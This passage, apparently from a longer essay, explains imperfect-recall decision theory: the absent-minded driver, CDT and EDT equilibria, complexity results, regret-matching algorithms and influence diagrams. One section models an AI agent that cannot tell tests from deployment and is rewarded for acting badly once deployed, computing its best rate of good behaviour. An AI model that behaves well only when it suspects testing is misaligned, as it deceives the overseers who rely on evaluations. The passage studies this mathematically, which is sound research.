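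- Exiting pays 0 at the first junction and 4 at the second, so it is worth 3/5 · 0 + 2/5 · 4 = 1.6.
- Continuing at the first junction takes her to the second, where her plan is worth 1/3 · 4 + 2/3 · 1 = 2. Continuing at the second pays 1. So continuing is worth 3/5 · 2 + 2/5 · 1 = 1.6.

The acts are equally good, so she has no reason to abandon the plan. No other plan passes this test:

| Plan p | Credence in the first junction | Exit now | Continue now |
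|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 3/4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 2/3 | 3/5 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |

The last row shows the simplest form of the puzzle. A driver who never randomises and plans to always continue will want to exit as soon as she reaches a junction.

Both sides accept the payoffs and the credence of 3/5. The driver in the paradox assumes that a new p would also apply at the second junction, because she would be in the same state of mind there. Aumann, Hart and Perry assume that each arrival is a separate decision and that her choice at the other junction stays as planned. They test only whether a single departure from the plan would raise her expected payoff. She doesn't have to think it likely that a reason to exit here would fail to move her at a junction she can't distinguish from this one, which may seem an odd thing to suppose.

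The reply has a weakness, because an indifferent driver has little reason to continue with probability exactly 2/3. At the junction, exiting for certain looks just as good to her, and she keeps to 2/3 only because that was her plan.

The paradoxical calculation is flawed because it applies the new p to a later junction but not to an earlier one. If her choice now indicates what she does at every junction of this kind, it also indicates how likely she was to get past the first, so her credence should change with p rather than stay fixed at 3/5.

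### Fresh draws and copied draws

Here is the driver's trip as a sampling program:

```
1  first  ← continue with p, exit with 1 − p
2  second ← continue with p, exit with 1 − p
3  payoff ← case (first, second) of
              (exit, either)       ↦ 0
              (continue, exit)     ↦ 4
              (continue, continue) ↦ 1
4  RETURN(payoff)
```

Lines 1 and 2 draw separately from the same distribution, so the average payoff is 4p − 3p². If line 2 is instead second ← first, it copies the first draw, and (continue, exit) can no longer occur. The driver then gets 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so the average is p, which is never more than 1.

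| p | Fresh draw at each junction | One draw, copied |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 2/3 | 4/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Game theorists call the first kind of plan a behavioural strategy and the second, which settles everything with one draw at the start, a mixed strategy. Fox and colleagues also describe behavioural mixtures, which randomise both at the start and at each junction. The driver might toss a coin at home to choose between p = 1/3 and p = 1, then draw afresh at each junction using the chosen p. Each of those plans is worth 1, so the mixture is too. No mixture can be worth more than 4/3, because no plan in it is.

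To represent her credence at a junction, the program needs a variable for where she is:

```
1  first    ← continue with 2/3, exit with 1/3
2  junction ← uniform{1, 2}
3  OBSERVE(junction = 1 or first = continue)
4  RETURN(junction)
```

Line 3 removes the case in which junction 2 is drawn but she has already left the road. This leaves 1/2 for the first junction and 1/3 for the second, which rescale to 3/5 and 2/5. As with Beauty's "today", the story itself includes no random draw of the junction. The Halpern–Tuttle rule instead divides each complete trip's probability equally among the junctions it reaches, which gives the first junction a credence of 1/3 + 1/2 · 2/3 = 2/3.

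### Payoffs as polynomials

The formula 4p − 3p² follows a general rule. To find the value of a policy in a one-player tree, we multiply the payoff at the end of each path by the probabilities along it, then add up the products. This value is always a polynomial in the player's probabilities. A path that visits the same information set twice can contribute a squared term, and three visits can contribute a cubed term.

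This explains why the driver has to randomise and most forgetful players do not. Without absent-mindedness, each path uses at most one probability from any information set, so if we hold the probabilities at all but one set fixed, the value is a straight-line function of the probabilities at that set. A straight line is highest at an end, so some single action is always at least as good as randomising. The driver's value is a curve that peaks between the ends, so he does better by randomising.

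The translation also works in reverse. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how to turn the polynomial 2x²y − 3xyz, with each variable between 0 and 1, into a tree. Chance picks one of two branches with equal probability. On one branch the player meets the information set for x twice and the one for y once, and gets 4 if she goes left every time. On the other she meets x, y and z once each, and gets −6 if she goes left every time. All other paths give 0. The payoffs are twice the coefficients because chance picks each branch only half the time. Solving decision problems with imperfect recall is therefore as hard as maximising polynomials of this kind.

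### Matching a belief rule to a decision theory

An agent at an information set needs a rule for her credences and a rule for what her choice affects. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, define two belief rules, both of which go back to Piccione and Rubinstein:

- Generalised thirding gives a decision point h in the information set I a credence of P(h)/Fr(I). Here P(h) is the probability of reaching h, and Fr(I) is the expected number of visits to I.
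- Generalised double halving gives a complete path z that passes through I a credence of P(z)/P(I), where P(I) is the probability of visiting I at least once. To get credences in decision points, it splits each path's share equally, as the Halpern–Tuttle rule does.

For the driver, Fr(I) is 1 + p and P(I) is 1, so the first rule gives a credence of 3/5 and the second gives 2/3.

As they did for Beauty, the decision theories differ over whether a departure from the policy happens at this visit only (CDT) or at every visit to the information set, past or future (EDT). For each pairing, we can calculate the p that the driver would have no wish to change:

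| | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Thirder | p = 2/3, averaging 1.33 | p ≈ 0.53, averaging 1.28 |
| Halfer | p ≈ 0.74, averaging 1.32 | p = 2/3, averaging 1.33 |

A thirder who uses EDT maximises 2(4p − 3p²)/(1 + p). She counts twice each trip that reaches the second junction. Only those trips have a payoff, so both payoffs are doubled, while dividing by 1 + p lowers the value of plans that reach the second junction often. A halfer who uses CDT puts too little weight on being at the second junction, so she continues too often. The other two pairings, thirder with CDT and halfer with EDT, choose the best plan, and they also gave Beauty the right price for her ticket.

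Tewolde and colleagues therefore study two kinds of equilibrium. In a CDT equilibrium, an agent who uses generalised thirding cannot gain by departing from her policy at a single visit. In an EDT equilibrium, an agent who uses generalised double halving cannot gain by changing her action probabilities at every visit to one information set while following the policy elsewhere.

In the CDT version, the slope of the expected payoff with respect to an action's probability equals the causal value of that action multiplied by the expected number of visits. For the driver, continuing is worth (4 − 6p)/(1 + p) more than exiting under CDT. Multiplying by her 1 + p expected visits gives 4 − 6p, which is the slope of 4p − 3p². This slope is zero at the best plan, p = 2/3, which explains the equality that Aumann, Hart and Perry found there. In general, CDT equilibria are exactly the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker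 (KKT) points of the payoff polynomial, which are the points that satisfy the usual slope condition for a maximum, adjusted for probabilities already at 0 or 1.

A policy can pass the slope test without being a maximum. Every ex ante optimal policy is an EDT equilibrium, and every EDT equilibrium is a CDT equilibrium, but Tewolde and colleagues give a game in which both converses fail. A player chooses left, centre or right, perhaps twice without knowing it, and later chooses X or Y. She earns 5 for playing left, then right, then X, and 1 for playing right first and then Y. If l, r and x are her probabilities of choosing left, right and X, her expected payoff is 5lrx + r(1 − x).

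| Policy | Worth | CDT equilibrium | EDT equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre, X | 0 | Yes | No |
| Right, Y | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Left or right at even odds, X | 1.25 | Yes | Yes |

A player who always picks centre cannot earn anything by changing one choice, because the payoff of 5 requires both a left and a right. Switching to even odds between left and right throughout the information set would earn 1.25, so EDT rules out the policy. EDT allows the second policy because improving on it requires changing the odds at both information sets together.

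Failures of that second kind can occur without absent-mindedness. In a 2024 example from Tewolde and colleagues, a player chooses left or right twice, forgetting the first choice before making the second. She gets 2 for right both times, 1 for left both times and nothing for a mixture. "Always left" is an equilibrium under both theories, since changing only one choice earns nothing, and it remains one if we raise the 2 to a million. Without absent-mindedness, the two kinds of equilibrium always coincide. When the player has only one information set, as the driver does, the EDT equilibria are exactly the optimal policies.

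### How hard each standard is to meet

Computer scientists classify problems by how the work needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most researchers believe that no such method exists. Problems in the classes PLS and CLS can always be solved by repeated small improvements, though this may take an enormous number of steps. CLS is contained in PLS and is probably easier. PPAD, which also contains CLS, includes the problem of finding an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

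The 2024 paper by Tewolde and colleagues collects the results, some of them from earlier work:

| | One player, very fine precision | One player, moderate precision | Several players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy, or Nash equilibrium | NP-complete | NP-complete | May not exist, and deciding whether one does is harder than NP |
| EDT equilibrium | PLS-complete | Fast | May not exist, and deciding whether one does is harder than NP |
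| CDT equilibrium | CLS-complete | Fast | Always exists, and finding one is PPAD-complete |

("Harder than NP" rests on the same sort of unproved but widely held belief. The EDT results for one player assume a fixed limit on the number of actions at each information set. Without a limit, even moderate precision is probably out of reach.)

Finding the optimal policy is hard even in trees with one information set and a depth of three. The hardness doesn't depend on chance moves either, because a forgetful player can produce the same randomness. Suppose she must choose left or right twice in one information set, and the game continues, with positive payoffs, only if her two choices differ. If she chooses left with probability p, the game continues with probability 2p(1 − p), so she will choose p = 1/2. When the game continues, she is equally likely to have gone left first or right first, as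 in a fair coin toss.

CDT equilibria are also easier to check. A causal deviation happens only once, so its value is linear in the new action probabilities, and it is enough to test each action separately. An evidential deviation changes the probabilities at several visits together, so checking it requires maximising a polynomial.

Tewolde and colleagues ask whether this makes causal reasoning more suitable for agents with limited computing power. It does make CDT equilibria a sensible target for a program. But the policy of always picking centre is very easy to find and worth nothing, so ease of computation is hardly a reason to think that an agent who has found such a policy is choosing well.

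### Sixty-one forgetful problems

In 2026, Tewolde and colleagues built the first set of benchmark problems for decisions with imperfect recall. Its 61 problems, some with millions of decision points, belong to three families.

The first family consists of simulation problems, in which a developer tests an AI agent before deploying it. The agent must not be able to tell a test from the real thing, or it could behave well only when tested, as Volkswagen's software did when it detected emissions tests. Tests and deployment therefore share an information set. In one example, the agent gets 10 for acting badly once deployed and 1 for acting well, and any bad act in a test ends the game with 0. The developer runs a test with probability 4/5, then a second with probability 4/5, and then deploys the agent. If the agent acts well with probability g, it expects

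(10 − 9g) · (1/5 + 4/25 · g + 16/25 · g²).

The second bracket is the chance of reaching deployment after zero, one or two tests. The agent's best policy is g ≈ 0.55, with an expected value of about 2.43, so testing makes it behave well a little over half the time. If both tests were certain to happen, the best g would be 20/27, or about 0.74.

"Always act badly", worth 2, is a CDT equilibrium here. An agent with that policy can only be at its first decision, which is in deployment with probability 1/5. A single good act would lose it 9 in deployment. In a test, the good act would let it through, and it would then go straight to deployment with probability 1/5 and collect 10. The expected loss is 1/5 · 9 = 1.8 and the expected gain is 4/5 · 1/5 · 10 = 1.6, so a single good act lowers the expected payoff. Two good acts in a row might raise it, but an agent that considers one departure from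 its policy at a time never evaluates them.

In the second family, the agent searches a network of people for hidden groups of suitable candidates, such as blood donors. To protect people's privacy, it must forget anyone it finds unsuitable. The task resembles a game of Battleship in which the player remembers the hits and forgets the misses. The third family consists of random trees with random payoffs.

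Tewolde and colleagues compared several algorithms on these problems. Gurobi, a commercial solver, searches for the true optimum. The others use the slope of the payoff to search only for a CDT equilibrium. Gradient descent (here ascent, since the aim is to maximize the payoff) moves the probabilities a small step in the direction of improvement, and the user must choose the step size. AMSGrad adapts its steps based on earlier slopes. Regret matching, a method from game theory that researchers later used to build strong poker programs, needs no step size. For each action, it keeps a running total of how much better that action looked than the current policy, then plays the actions with positive totals in proportion to those totals. The variant RM+ also resets any negative total to zero.

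The driver's problem shows how RM+ works. Her two slopes are 4 − 2p for continuing and 4p for exiting. Suppose she starts at p = 1/2:

| Round | p | Slope for continue | Slope for exit | Totals afterwards (continue, exit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 0.5, 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.5, 2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 0.8 | 2.74, 1.44 |
| 4 | 0.656 | 2.69 | 2.62 | 2.76, 1.40 |
| 5 | 0.664 | | | |

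After two large swings, it is within 0.003 of the best plan. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 would go from 0.5 to 0.55 and then to 0.585.

Each algorithm had four hours for most problems. The results for six of them were:

| Algorithm | Matched the best value any algorithm found | Converged | Average rank for convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 36.1% | 27.9% | 8.00 |
| Gradient descent | 44.3% | 72.1% | 5.08 |
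| AMSGrad | 60.7% | 98.4% | 3.35 |
| Regret matching | 70.5% | 83.6% | 2.80 |
| RM+ | 70.5% | 90.2% | 2.70 |
| Predictive regret matching | 73.8% | 78.7% | 4.24 |

Gurobi failed beyond about 100,000 decision points on the simulation problems and about 20,000 on the others. Tewolde and colleagues conclude that regret matching consistently beats gradient descent, often by orders of magnitude. The table shows that it is consistently faster, but usually by a factor of less than twenty where both methods finished. On the largest simulation problem, RM+ took about 7 minutes and gradient descent took 45. The difference is bigger on the problems that gradient descent did not finish. AMSGrad converged most often, but its reported results are the best of 27 settings for each problem, while regret matching has no settings to tune.

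The slope-following methods reached the true optimum on most of the problems where Gurobi could establish it, which is better than the theory guarantees. On one random tree of about 7,000 points, however, Gurobi found a policy worth 0.53, and none of the other methods got above 0.50.

Regret matching's large first steps can also make it fail. Suppose the payoff is 16p²(1 − p)², which is greatest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1. From any other starting point between 0 and 1, the first step goes to p = 0 or p = 1. The payoff and both slopes are zero there, so the method stops. In the driver's problem, the method also reached p = 1 after one round, but the slope for exiting there was 4, so it moved back.

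### One decision rule, two choices

A tree represents the driver's forgetfulness by grouping two points into an information set. Fox and colleagues represent it with an influence diagram, a causal graph that has nodes for decisions and payoffs as well as for chance events. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when she makes it. To this they add a node for each decision rule, meaning the odds that the agent uses:

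```
decision rule --> choice at junction 1 --> payoff
decision rule --> choice at junction 2 --> payoff
```

Each arrow out of the rule stands for an independent draw from it, as in the program with two sampling lines. An agent is absent-minded if one rule has arrows to two or more of her decisions. If her decisions have separate rules but she has forgotten what she saw or chose earlier, Fox and colleagues call her forgetful. An ordinary influence diagram looks the same in both cases because it leaves out the rules. To tell the cases apart in a tree, we have to check whether any path passes through the same information set twice.

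The diagram also shows how the driver in the paradox and her critics disagree. Setting the decision rule by hand changes both choices and gives 4p − 3p². Setting one choice by hand leaves the rule and the other choice unchanged, which is the departure that Aumann, Hart and Perry allow. The calculation that led to p = 1/3 differs from both because it changes the present choice and any later one but not an earlier one.

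The diagram is less convenient for calculating the driver's credence. It includes a choice at junction 2 on every trip, even if she left the road at junction 1, in which case the choice doesn't affect the payoff. To recover the 3/5, we would have to add a variable for her location and condition on her having reached it, as in the program.

A single absent-minded agent always has a best policy, but a game between two agents may have no equilibrium. Fox and colleagues show this with a version of matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Alice chooses heads or tails. Bob's coin starts heads up, and he may turn it over or leave it. If he leaves it, he sees heads, cannot tell whether he has already decided, and decides again. Turning it over the second time transfers 2 from his payoff to Alice's.

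Let t be the probability that Bob turns the coin at each decision. He pays the penalty with probability t(1 − t). If Alice picks heads and tails equally often, the rest of the game has an expected value of zero for both players, so Bob loses 2t(1 − t) on average and should choose t = 0 or t = 1. One of these two extremes is best for him whatever odds Alice uses. But if he always turns the coin or never does, Alice can win every time, and he will then want to switch to the other extreme. So no pair of behavioural strategies is stable.

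A mixed strategy solves Bob's problem. He tosses a coin before the game and then either always turns the penny or never does, which makes him unpredictable and avoids the penalty. The same method would limit the driver to a payoff of 1. Fox and colleagues point out that allowing mixed strategies can change the specification of the game, because the diagram needs an extra node that carries the result of the toss to both decisions. Adding this node requires care in the driver's case, because if she could carry the result on a slip of paper, she could also tear the slip at the first junction and collect 4 on every trip.
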